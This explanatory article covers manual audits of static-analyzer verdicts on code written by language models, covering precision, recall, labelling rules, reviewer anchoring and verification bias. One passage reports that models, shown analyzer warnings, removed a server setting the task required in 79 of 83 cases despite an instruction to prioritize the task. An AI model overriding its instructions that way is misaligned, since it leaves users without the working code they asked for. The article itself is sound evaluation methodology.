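# Manual audits of static-analyzer verdicts on code written by language models

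## What the analyzers decide and what an audit measures

Language models write a growing amount of code, and some of it is insecure, meaning that an attacker could use it to read a database, for example, or run commands on a server. Researchers measure how often this happens with benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks. They give the tasks to a model and sort its answers into secure and insecure ones. A benchmark can yield thousands of answers, so researchers usually sort them with a static analyzer, a program that inspects source code without running it and issues a warning wherever the code matches a rule. The model's insecure-code rate is the share of its answers that receive a warning. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) found that about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable.

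Static analyzers warn about harmless code and miss real flaws, so a rate based on their output partly reflects the analyzer as well as the model. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a survey of research on secure code generation, that a label from a static check is a property of the checker, not of the code, as a blocked attack is. They also find that most benchmarks still rely on static checks of short functions, one weakness at a time.

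A manual audit estimates how much of the reported rate of insecure code is due to the analyzer's errors. Security reviewers read code that the analyzer has already classified, decide for themselves which pieces are insecure, and count how often the analyzer was right.

### From a prompt to an insecure-code rate

Pearce and colleagues used the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of weakness classes maintained by the organisation MITRE. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a program's input. For each of 18 classes, they prepared three unfinished programs in Python or C that a careless programmer could complete in a way that introduces the weakness. Each unfinished program was a task, and the class it was written to test was its target weakness. They gave Copilot each unfinished program as a prompt and requested 25 completions,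 or versions of the missing code. After they removed duplicates and code that would not compile, 1,084 programs remained from the 54 tasks. For most tasks, they then ran CodeQL, a static analyzer from GitHub, with its rules restricted to the target weakness.

One warning from an analyzer is a finding. The analyzer's verdict on a completion is "flagged" if there is at least one finding and "passed" if there is none, and the rate follows by division:

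insecure-code rate = flagged completions ÷ all completions judged

With the authors' own verdicts on the tasks that CodeQL did not mark, the count came to 477 insecure programs out of 1,084, or 44%. (The 40% for the whole study also takes in a set of variations on one SQL task and a set of hardware designs.)

That number depends heavily on rules the researchers set in advance. Only the target weakness counts, so a login function with a SQL injection counts as secure if the task was about password storage. Copilot sometimes built a dangerous SQL string but stopped before sending it to a database, and Pearce and colleagues marked such code as not vulnerable. They also assumed that any function the completion called but did not define was safe. They chose these rules, which all lower the rate, to avoid overstating the problem. They did not check whether the code did its job, so a completion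 that updates a database record when the prompt asked for a deletion still counts in the denominator.

Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark turns the procedure around and lets the analyzer write the exam. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, ran Meta's Insecure Code Detector (ICD) over a large body of open-source code and collected the places where it found a risky practice. Each place became a test in one of two ways. For an autocomplete test, the prompt is the ten lines of code before the risky line. For an instruct test, a language model translates the risky code and its surroundings into a request in plain English. The model under test answers, the ICD scans the answer, and the benchmark reports a pass rate:

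pass rate = (passed autocomplete tests + passed instruct tests) ÷ (all autocomplete tests + all instruct tests)

The insecure-code rate is the share of tests a model fails. It averaged 30% across seven models, and CodeLlama-34b-instruct, the most capable coding model of the seven, failed 25%.

The ICD both finds the insecure code used to build the tests and grades the models' answers, so an insecure practice that none of its rules covers never becomes a test and goes undetected if a model writes it in answer to another one. The denominator also differs from the Copilot study's, because Pearce and colleagues discarded code that did not compile, while Bhatt and colleagues built the ICD to handle incomplete and unparseable text. A model that writes unusable code could therefore do well on security. Bhatt and colleagues were aware of this and reported a separate quality score, which measures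 how closely a completion resembles the original human code.

### How the four tools reach a verdict

The published audits mostly cover four analyzers, which differ in how much of a program they examine before reporting a finding.

Bandit analyzes only Python. According to its documentation, it parses each file into a syntax tree, whose nodes include calls, strings and assignments, and runs checks called plugins against the nodes. The check for SQL injection, *B608*, looks for strings that resemble SQL statements and are part of some kind of string building. By default it reports them with low confidence. The check's code on GitHub raises the confidence to medium when the string is inside a call that executes a database query. A benchmark that treats every finding as a flag ignores this difference in confidence.

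Semgrep supports many languages and searches code for patterns. The simplest rule is a fragment of code with placeholders, and the tool reports every place where the source matches it. One such rule, in the documentation of the code-scanning vendor CodeAnt AI, matches SQL text joined to a variable in programs that use psycopg2, a Python library for the PostgreSQL database. Its message warns of an injection "if the variable is user-controlled". The rule does not check that condition, so the person reading the warning must determine whether a user controls the variable.

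According to GitHub, CodeQL turns source files into a database, runs queries against it, and interprets the results. For compiled languages, it collects information by monitoring the normal build, so it suits a finished project better than a loose fragment. Many of its security queries use data-flow analysis, which GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes as computing the values a variable can hold at various points in a program and where the program uses them. Such a query returns paths from a source to a sink, which GitHub's *CodeQL glossary* defines as the places where information can enter and where it can end up. For Python, the query in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* reports a path when user-provided data reaches a database query without enough sanitization, meaning code that makes the input harmless.

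The ICD's rules are written in weggli (a pattern language for C and C++), Semgrep, and regular expressions, which match plain text without parsing it. Together they describe about 189 patterns for 50 CWEs in eight languages. Bhatt and colleagues don't list Rust among the languages that weggli or Semgrep covers, so Rust presumably depends on regular expressions alone. They say the ICD is meant to find insecure practices, which are risky ways of coding whether or not anyone could attack the particular program, and they distinguish these from specific vulnerabilities. An auditor who accepts only specific vulnerabilities as correct findings will therefore count many of the ICD's findings as errors.

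### One SQL query, two verdicts

The difference between a pattern and a data-flow path shows up in two lines of Python:

```python
def find_user(name):
    return f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
```

If `name` is `' OR '1'='1`, the condition holds for every row, so a database that ran this query would return every user. Bandit's check matches because the code inserts a variable into a string that looks like SQL. CodeQL's query does not match, because the function returns the string without sending it to a database and nothing indicates where `name` comes from.

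Suppose the same file contains a web handler that reads `name` from a visitor's request, calls `find_user` and executes the result. This creates a complete path from source to sink, so both tools should flag the file. Suppose instead that the rest of the program only ever calls `find_user("admin")`. No attacker's input can then reach the query, but Bandit still flags the file, while CodeQL still passes it.

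*Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a GitHub issue thread about CodeQL, records such a dispute over a function that assembled a SQL query, which Bandit flagged and CodeQL did not. A respondent explained that CodeQL treats a string that looks like an injection as safe until user-controlled data flows into it and the program executes it. After the user supplied more code, a different reason emerged. CodeQL had no model of DataFrames, the data tables of the Python library Pandas, and this was at least one cause of the missing result. The respondent also guessed that Bandit's approach is more heuristic and produces more results, probably with more false positives.

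Under the first explanation, CodeQL and Bandit apply different standards for what deserves a warning, and a reviewer could accept either verdict, depending on whether the audit is about insecure practices or exploitable vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can trigger in the program as written). Under the second, if the data comes from a user, CodeQL has missed a flaw because it has no model of the library. The first situation should be common with model-written code, since a completion is often a fragment whose caller does not exist yet. Pearce and colleagues' rule for unfinished SQL strings in effect applies CodeQL's standard.

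### The four outcomes

Once reviewers have labelled the completions, each one falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented audit of 100 completions:

| | Reviewers: insecure | Reviewers: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyzer: flagged** | 24 true positives | 6 false positives | 30 |
| **Analyzer: passed** | 16 false negatives | 54 true negatives | 70 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

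"True" and "false" here mean that the analyzer agrees or disagrees with the reviewers, who can also be wrong. The table gives four measures, which differ mainly in which row or column total is the denominator.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged completions that the reviewers also call insecure | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |
| Recall | share of insecure completions that the analyzer flagged | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |
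| Specificity | share of secure completions that the analyzer passed | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% |
| False omission rate | share of passed completions that the reviewers call insecure | 16 ÷ 70 = 23% |

Authors most like to quote precision, but an analyzer with a single, very careful rule could reach 100% precision and still miss nearly every flaw. Bhatt and colleagues report both precision (96%) and recall (79%) for the ICD. GitHub grades the precision of its Python SQL-injection query as "high" but gives no percentage, and the grade cannot replace an audit of model-written code.

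A benchmark built on this invented analyzer would report an insecure-code rate of 30%, while the reviewers found 40%. The ten-point gap is the 16 false negatives minus the 6 false positives. Because the two kinds of error offset each other, a plausible total is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right. With 16 false positives instead of 6, the benchmark would have reported exactly 40%, even though the analyzer got 32 of the 100 completions wrong. The audit in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) found a similar pattern. Semgrep passed 60% of the completions and the reviewers passed 61%, but they agreed on only 65% of them.

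Precision measured on one model's code also shouldn't be assumed to hold for another's. Suppose the same analyzer, with 60% recall and 90% specificity, checks 100 completions from a safer model, of which the reviewers call only 10 insecure. It flags 6 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 secure ones. Its precision is 6 ÷ 15 = 40%, half what it was for the first model, although its recall and specificity are unchanged. The false omission rate falls to 4 ÷ 85, about 5%. The benchmark now overstates the share of insecure completions, reporting 15% where the reviewers find 10%, after understating it for the first model, at 30% instead of 40%. As a result, it shows a twofold difference between the models when the reviewers find a fourfold one. This calculation assumes that recall and specificity are the same for both models, but they may differ if the models tend to make different kinds of mistakes.

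### Hand inspection in published studies

Researchers have read completions by hand since the earliest studies, though mostly for purposes other than checking the analyzer. Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL where they could and inspected the code themselves where a weakness needed more context or did not fit into a query. Their tables list one marker for each task. By a count of these tables, they marked 14 of the 54 software tasks by hand, covering 270 of the 1,084 programs. The 14 are every task on unrestricted file upload, missing authentication, exposure of sensitive information, and poorly protected credentials, plus one task on input validation and one on the use of freed memory. They also marked all 18 hardware tasks (198 Verilog programs) by hand because they had no suitable tool. They used CodeQL for everything else, including all 407 programs in the set of SQL variations.

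This division of labour made sense because, as Pearce (2022) wrote on a slide for *In Need of 'Pair' Review*, a talk about the study, "Manual analysis does not scale!" But either the researchers or CodeQL marked each task, not both, so the study has no paired verdicts from which to calculate CodeQL's precision or recall. The researchers found 48% of their 270 programs vulnerable and CodeQL flagged 43% of its 814, but the two sets covered different tasks and weaknesses, which could alone explain the gap.

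Four years later the comparison was still rare. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed 2025 papers from top-tier software-engineering venues and found nine on code generation. Eight used a static analyzer to evaluate the code, most often CodeQL or Bandit. Firouzi and Ghafari classified five as including some manual inspection, and one of those five used no analyzer. The papers with manual inspection seldom reported how the human judgments differed from the tool's. The sample is small, and the survey left out security conferences, where practices may differ.

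Firouzi and Ghafari give three examples of manual review. In a study of Copilot code from public GitHub projects, Fu and colleagues had two reviewers inspect the insecure code that remained after filtering, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The value here measures how well the reviewers agreed with each other, not how well they agreed with the analyzers. Tony and colleagues, in a study of automatically optimized prompts, reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL and discarded the false positives. Gong and colleagues counted a completion as vulnerable if CodeQL, Bandit or a human reviewer flagged it.

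The last two procedures both add human judgment, but they bias the rate in opposite directions. Applied to the invented audit above, Tony and colleagues' method removes the 6 false positives but doesn't find the 16 misses, so the reported rate is 24%. Gong and colleagues' method adds the 16 misses but keeps the 6 false positives, because a reviewer cannot overturn a flag, so the rate is 46%. The analyzer alone gives 30% and the reviewers alone give 40%. A reader who learns only that a study "included manual review" cannot tell which of these rates it reports unless the four cells are also published.

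## What the reviewers are asked and how they label

The four cells of an audit depend on what the reviewers count as insecure, and reviewers who can only label warnings "true" or "false" can mean different things by those words. *Automating Static Analysis Alert Handling with Machine Learning* (Flynn, 2018) describes this happening in a project at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that pooled analyzer warnings several organisations had sorted by hand. One collaborator marked a warning as true if the problem it named was real, while another marked it as true if anything was wrong with the code, even when the warning was mistaken. Flynn's group responded with a lexicon of labels and 12 written rules for applying them.

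Auditors of model-written code face the same choices, and each choice changes the analyzer's score. The invented audit of 100 completions illustrates the size of these changes. It found 24 true positives, 6 false positives, 16 false negatives and 54 true negatives, so the analyzer's precision was 80% and its recall was 60%.

### The target weakness or any weakness

Pearce and colleagues counted only each task's target weakness, and some later reviewers did the same. In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), a replication of their study, two coders read 141 completions by hand and ignored everything except the weakness under test. When they judged tasks on poorly protected credentials (CWE-522), they did not consider the strength of the hashing algorithm, which scrambles a password before storage, so a completion could count as secure even if its hash was easy to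 crack.

This causes trouble when the analyzer runs all its rules but the reviewers look for only one weakness. Suppose 8 of the 24 true positives are insecure only because of a non-target weakness, which the analyzer correctly reported. Reviewers who look only for the target call those 8 secure, and precision falls to 16 ÷ 30 = 53%, although the analyzer has made no new mistake. The auditor can fix this by discarding the analyzer's non-target findings too. That removes the 8 flags, and if it also removes 2 of the 6 false positives, precision returns to 16 ÷ 20 = 80%. If 6 of the 16 missed completions also had only a non-target weakness, 26 insecure completions remain and recall is 16 ÷ 26 = 62%, close to the original 24 ÷ 40 = 60%.

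Firouzi and Ghafari labelled only the target weakness, with a kappa of 0.94 between their reviewers. Both of their analyzers often reported other weakness classes too, and their labels can't show whether those findings were right.

### Insecure practice or exploitable vulnerability

Reviewers who look for insecure practices would call `find_user` insecure, while those who look for exploitable vulnerabilities would first need to see its caller. If an attacker could exploit 12 of the 24 true positives and 4 of the 16 false negatives, counting only exploitable code as vulnerable would lower precision from 80% to 12 ÷ 30 = 40% and raise recall from 60% to 12 ÷ 16 = 75%.

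Flynn's lexicon has separate labels for whether a warning is true and whether the code is risky. A warning is true if the code violates the condition named in the warning. A supplementary label, "dangerous construct", marks risky code whether or not the warning is true. In one of Flynn's examples, a C function writes a file name into a buffer of 128 bytes and limits the write to 128 bytes, so the warning about an overrun is false. But the programmer typed 128 instead of the named constant that sets the buffer's size. A later change to the constant could make the code unsafe, so the reviewer also labels the code a dangerous construct.

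Under one of the 12 rules, auditors must assume that inputs to a program module, including function parameters, may be malicious unless they have a strong guarantee otherwise. A reviewer of `find_user` therefore doesn't have to ask where `name` comes from, but still has to decide whether a SQL string that the function never executes counts as a violation.

Published audits sometimes mix the standards. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), a human expert checked CodeQL and Semgrep warnings in projects written by language models, and precision was 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep. The paper describes the check as one of exploitability and reachability, but the expert judged whether the code violated the CWE's definition, and the paper calls the confirmed warnings "insecure coding patterns". Both figures would probably be lower if the expert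 had confirmed warnings only when an attacker had a way to exploit the code.

Reviewers also need to decide whether partial protection counts as secure. *Enhancing Security of AI-Based Code Synthesis with GitHub Copilot* (2024) labelled completions by hand instead of using analyzers, because of the analyzers' false negatives, and classed code with only some of the crucial checks on its parameters as partially secure. With ordinary prompts, 10 of 25 completions were secure, 8 were partially secure and 7 were insecure. The insecure-code rate is therefore 28% if partial protection counts as secure and 60% if it doesn't. The best prompting method lowered the first rate by 12 percentage points and the second by 8.

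### Counting completions or findings

Suppose an analyzer flags four completions. Three have one correct finding each, and the fourth has seven findings, all about the same harmless pattern. Precision is 3 ÷ 4 = 75% if the reviewers count completions and 3 ÷ 10 = 30% if they count findings. Benchmarks count completions in their insecure-code rates, so 75% is the relevant figure for them. The 30% figure matters more to a developer who has to read the warnings.

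Counting completions instead of individual findings can hide errors. Suppose a completion contains a SQL injection vulnerability, but the analyzer flags only a harmless `assert` statement. The reviewers label the completion insecure, so it counts as a true positive even though the analyzer missed the vulnerability. To prevent this, an auditor can require that at least one finding match the weakness the reviewers found.

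Auditors who count findings must decide how to handle duplicates. In another of Flynn's examples, a C function requests memory, doesn't check whether it received any, and then writes to the first and last positions. Each write triggers a warning about a null pointer, which is a pointer that doesn't refer to usable memory. Flynn marks the warning about the last position as "dependent", because fixing the earlier one would also remove it. If the analyzer also issues one false warning, precision is 2 ÷ 3 = 67% when the auditor counts the dependent warning as correct and 1 ÷ 2 = 50% when the auditor drops it.

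Recall is even harder to calculate from findings because the denominator would be every flaw in the code, including those no tool reported. Two reviewers could also reasonably count the same missing check as one flaw or three.

### Code and tasks that don't fit the question

A completion that does nothing is secure, so it counts as a true negative if the analyzer doesn't flag it. Suppose 20 of the 54 true negatives are empty functions. Removing them leaves precision and recall unchanged, because neither measure uses true negatives. Specificity falls from 90% to 34 ÷ 40 = 85%, and the false omission rate rises from 23% to 16 ÷ 50 = 32%. The benchmark's insecure-code rate rises from 30% to 30 ÷ 80 = 38%.

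Some tasks can't produce the weakness they are meant to test. In a path traversal attack, for example, an attacker makes a program open a file it shouldn't. If a task's prompt requires a fixed file name, every completion that follows the prompt is safe from this attack, so every flag for it is a false positive. If the invented audit included 10 more flagged completions from such tasks, precision would fall to 24 ÷ 40 = 60% and recall would stay at 60%. If reviewers mark these tasks, readers can recalculate without them.

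Other tasks require the behaviour that the analyzer warns about. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), the researchers gave models an analyzer's warnings to help them write safer code. Some tasks, from the BaxBench benchmark, required a server that accepts network connections, and the analyzer flagged the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to prioritize the task. A reviewer looking for risky practices could uphold such a warning, while one who has read the task would probably reject it. Reviewers should therefore see the prompt along with the completion.

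Reviewers need a label for code they can't judge. Flynn's lexicon has "complex" for warnings that would take too long to decide and "unknown" as the default. If reviewers confirm 18 of 30 flags, reject 6 and leave 6 open, precision is 75% without the open cases. With them, it could be anywhere from 60%, if all 6 flags are wrong, to 80%, if all 6 are right.

### Fragments without a program

Missing context is a common reason reviewers can't decide. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), security researchers examined functions from popular datasets for training vulnerability detectors and found that they could almost never tell from the function alone whether it was vulnerable. Vulnerable functions were often vulnerable only because of how other code called them, and many harmless functions would have been vulnerable with a different caller.

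Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) encountered this problem in *Secure Coding with AI*. They extracted 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code, averaging about 19 lines each, from DevGPT, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub and the forum Hacker News. They ran four analyzers (Snyk, Semgrep, Flawfinder and Cppcheck) on the code without compiling or repairing it first. Many fragments would not have compiled because of syntax errors or missing parts.

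The analyzers issued 959 warnings. Flawfinder issued 679 of these, most of them minor notes. Belozerov and colleagues narrowed the set to 114 files, each with at least one warning, for a total of 141 warnings. They usually took one file from each conversation, typically from its last step. The first author reviewed all 114 files, and the other two discussed and validated his findings. They confirmed 56 security issues in 48 files and marked the other warnings as false positives.

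Reviewers confirmed an issue in 42% of the files they reviewed, and confirmed roughly 40% of the warnings they reviewed. The second figure is approximate because two analyzers sometimes reported the same issue. Neither figure covers the full set of 959 warnings, most of which were removed before the review. Recall can't be calculated from the study because files that all four analyzers had passed were not reviewed. The study is also only partly an audit of model-written code, because 25 of the 56 issues were in code that users had pasted into their prompts.

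Whether a reviewer rejects a warning can depend heavily on the surrounding lines. In one rejected warning, an analyzer flagged `memcpy`, a C function that copies a block of memory and can overrun its destination. The copy was safe because the code checked the size on an earlier line. If the fragment had started one line later, a reviewer would have seen an unchecked copy and might have confirmed the warning. Flynn's rule about malicious inputs implies that they should confirm it, but a reviewer who assumes the missing code makes the copy safe would reject it. On short fragments, the assumption reviewers make about missing code could change many labels.

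In a post about the study, *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the authors say that running the analyzers was relatively straightforward, while interpreting the warnings was much harder and became the main bottleneck. Their labels also changed over time. In October 2024 they had confirmed 32 issues in the older part of the dataset. By September 2025, four of these were gone from the list. One was a warning about `strlen`, which measures the length of a text and can read too far if the text has no end marker. Here the text was the constant "eth0", which always has one. In 2024, Belozerov and colleagues had counted this as a confirmed issue that GPT-4o failed to find. In 2025 they cited it as a case where GPT-4o was more accurate than the analyzer. (One of the 64 files had also dropped out of the selection, which may explain one of the other three.)

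### From written criteria to published labels

An audit protocol starts with written criteria that settle all these choices before anyone labels the main sample. These need testing, because reviewers discover ambiguities only when they apply the criteria. Flynn's team trained three groups of engineers on its rules and revised the rules in response. The two coders in the Copilot replication first labelled 12 completions together, three for each weakness class, to agree on an approach.

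Two reviewers should then label the completions independently. Many audits do this for only some of them. The Copilot coders divided the remaining completions between them and cross-checked only 20. In Firouzi and Ghafari's audit, one reviewer read all 1,080 completions and a second read 108, one for each task, so 972 labels come from one person. Reading one completion per task is a sensible way to find tasks that the reviewers interpret differently, but it is unlikely to catch the main reviewer's occasional mistakes.

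Reviewers usually discuss disputes first. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers took whatever they couldn't resolve to a faculty expert. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can write rules for static analyzers, three annotators labelled 200 tasks at three stages of grading, and the majority decided. The researchers calculated the annotators' agreement from the 1,800 original labels, before any majority vote. Reviewers who have talked through every dispute agree on everything, so a figure calculated afterwards wouldn't show how clear the criteria were.

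The last step is to publish the labels. A useful release contains the prompts and completions, the analyzer's version and findings, each reviewer's original label, and the final label with a reason. Readers can then recount the results under a different standard. They can see the four vanished DevGPT issues only because Belozerov and colleagues published their lists from both years.

### How Cohen's kappa works

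Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. To see how it corrects for chance, suppose reviewers A and B each label the same 100 completions:

| | B: insecure | B: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: insecure** | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| **A: secure** | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 45 = 80 completions, so the observed agreement is 0.80. To find the agreement expected by chance, imagine that each reviewer keeps their own share of "insecure" labels but hands the labels out at random. Both would say "insecure" in 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of cases and "secure" in 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, which makes 0.50 together. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

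kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

CheckerBench used a language model to grade the agents' work and compared its decisions with the annotators' majority. The two matched on 92.67% of 600 items, against 50.60% expected by chance, so kappa was (0.9267 − 0.5060) ÷ (1 − 0.5060) = 0.852.

Kappa also depends on how common insecure code is. Suppose the reviewers label 100 completions. They agree that 90 are secure and 2 are insecure, and each labels 4 more as insecure that the other labels as secure. They agree on 92%, more than in the table. But each labels only 6% as insecure, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and kappa is only 0.29. If an auditor publishes the whole table, readers can tell whether kappa is low because the reviewers often disagreed or because insecure code is rare.

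A high kappa means that the reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, but they may both have been wrong. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a completion that was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com. The code checked the address with a text pattern, and neither CodeQL nor Semgrep reported a risk. But an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` could pass, and a browser would then go to evil.com because it treats the part before the @ as a user name. Two reviewers who didn't know this trick would both call the code secure. On a set of such tasks, their kappa could be 1 even if many of their labels were wrong.

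Reviewers also agree more easily when they look for one named weakness than when they look for any flaw, so a kappa from a target-only audit isn't comparable with one from an open-ended audit. Firouzi and Ghafari report high agreement but still list human bias as a threat to their labels.

Many accepted labels can be wrong. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites work by Croft and colleagues, who found that 20 to 71% of labels were inaccurate in datasets of vulnerable functions. Those labels came from security fixes in software projects, so the range does not estimate the error rate of a careful manual audit. To test whether reviewers are correct, an auditor needs evidence independent of their judgment, such as a working attack.

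### Hiding the tool's verdict

A reviewer who first reads "SQL injection, line 12" will probably start at line 12 and may look for reasons to agree. Reviewers who know that the analyzer found nothing may read less carefully. Psychologists call this influence of initial information anchoring, and in an audit it makes the analyzer look better than it is. If anchored reviewers accept 3 of the 6 false positives in the invented audit as real flaws and overlook 8 of the 16 flaws the analyzer missed, measured precision rises from 80% to 27 ÷ 30 = 90%, and measured recall from 60% to 27 ÷ 35 = 77%.

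Experiments have shown anchoring in people who judge how easy code is to understand. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), researchers randomly varied a score that supposedly measured this, and the score had a large effect on developers' own ratings. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) concludes that validation studies anchor people when they show them a tool's score and ask whether they agree. The effect on security reviewers may be smaller, because whether code has a SQL injection is less subjective than how readable it feels.

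The recent evidence on security verdicts is indirect, because it comes from language models that audit code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations on C and C++ functions, using a vulnerable and a repaired version of each function. They gave the models analyzer-style notes, some of them false. A false assurance claimed that the code contained a safety check that was missing. A false alarm claimed that a check was missing when the repaired code had one.

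False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The same model correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because it looked for the check after reading the alarm and found it.

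If human reviewers behaved the same way, an audit that shows them the verdicts would inflate recall more than precision, because they would challenge wrong flags but trust wrong passes. Whether they would behave this way is quite uncertain. Liu and Gao's assurances were also specific claims about particular lines, whereas an analyzer that passes a completion usually prints nothing.

When reviewers label whole completions, the auditor can easily hide the analyzer's verdicts by mixing flagged and passed completions, removing the analyzer's output, and giving the reviewers only the prompt, the code and the criteria. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) checked a language model that graded audit findings. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the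 model on 48.

Reviewers can't judge a finding without reading it, so an audit of findings can't be blind to the analyzer's output. The reviews in the DevGPT study and in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities* also covered only flagged code, so the reviewers knew that every file had at least one warning. The DevGPT reviewers still rejected more than half of the warnings, so they can't have deferred much to the analyzers. Having reviewers record their own verdict on the code before they open the findings is a partial remedy. Liu and Gao cite research on AI-assisted decisions in which people relied less on a system's wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it.

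## Which completions to review and how many

Firouzi and Ghafari's main reviewer read every completion. Auditors of larger benchmarks review a sample, and how they draw it determines which measures they can calculate.

### Flagged, passed or both

Suppose an analyzer has judged 1,000 completions, flagging 200 and passing 800, and the reviewers have time to read 100.

Reviewers could read only flagged completions. If they call 80% of these insecure, precision is 80%, and about 160 of the 200 flagged completions are insecure. This design is convenient because reviewers can use the warnings to find the code they need to check, and several audits of CodeQL and Semgrep use it. But it barely constrains recall, which could be anywhere from 160 ÷ 960 = 17%, if all 800 passed completions are insecure, to 100%, if none are.

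They could instead read only passed completions. If they call 20% of these insecure, the false omission rate is 20% and the analyzer missed about 160 insecure completions. Recall is still unknown, but it can't exceed about 56%, because even if all 200 flagged completions were insecure, the analyzer would have caught only 200 of 360. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) used this design for 90 programs from six weakness classes in which Bandit and Semgrep had flagged nothing.

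To estimate recall, reviewers have to read both flagged and passed completions. The simplest way is to draw 100 completions at random from all 1,000. On average, this gives 20 flagged completions, of which 16 are insecure, and 80 passed ones, of which 16 are insecure, so recall is 16 ÷ 32 = 50%. But the precision estimate then depends on only 20 completions, and would depend on about two if the analyzer had flagged 2% of the code instead of 20%. Auditors can avoid this by setting a quota for each group, such as 50 flagged and 50 passed, but then they have to weight the results.

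### Verification bias

Here is what the reviewers might find with those quotas:

| | Insecure | Secure | Reviewed | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| **Passed** | 10 | 40 | 50 | 800 |

An auditor who pools the sample sees 50 insecure completions, 40 of them flagged, and reports a recall of 80%. That is wrong, because each flagged completion in the sample represents 4 in the benchmark and each passed one represents 16. Scaled to the true sizes, there are 40 × 4 = 160 flagged insecure completions and 10 × 16 = 160 missed ones:

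recall = 160 ÷ (160 + 160) = 50%

Pooling has the opposite effect on specificity, making it too low. The pooled figure is 40 ÷ 50 = 80%, and the weighted figure is 640 ÷ 680 = 94%. Precision and the false omission rate need no weighting, since each is calculated from a single row of the table.

Medical statisticians call this error verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the more reliable examination that would confirm it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, and so learn little about the cancers the blood test misses.

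Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, work through a real case, a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Doctors checked 427 of the 1,423 positive results with an invasive examination, but only 44 of the 1,265 negative ones. Among the patients they checked, the scan had caught 195 of 200 cases of heart disease, which suggests a recall (doctors say sensitivity) of 97.5%. After weighting, it was 81.9%. The correction comes from the statisticians Begg and Greenes, and it is the same calculation as above:

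recall = (flagged × precision) ÷ (flagged × precision + passed × false omission rate)

The formula is valid only if, within each group, the choice of whom to check doesn't depend on who is actually ill. When Arifin and Yusof used a method that allows for such a dependence, their estimate fell to 71%. In a code audit, the auditor controls the choice and can draw completions at random within each group. If reviewers instead pick the passed completions that look suspicious, they will find more flaws, but the formula will overestimate how many the analyzer missed.

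The choice of tasks can bias recall, and weighting can't correct that. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* reports recall of 80 to 94% on tasks selected because analyzers flag their solutions.

If an audit covers two analyzers, the completions fall into four groups: flagged by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Each group needs its own sample and weight. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg and Greenes method to three tests in this way.

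### What a small sample can support

Another 50 completions from the same group would probably give a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version, for a share p in a sample of n, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This works poorly in small samples. If reviewers confirm 12 of 15 flags, the interval runs from 60% to slightly above 100%, which is impossible. If they find no insecure code in 50 passed completions, it runs from 0% to 0%, as though they had proved that the analyzer misses nothing. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that textbook 95% intervals captured the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. They recommend either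 Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 12 of 15 this gives (0.928 ± 0.240) ÷ 1.256, or 55% to 93%. In effect the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%, and it pulls harder when the sample is small. These are the intervals for some plausible audit sizes:

| Completions reviewed | Interval if 80% are insecure | Upper limit if none is insecure |
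|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55–93% | 20% |
| 50 | 67–89% | 7% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 4% |
| 200 | 74–85% | 2% |

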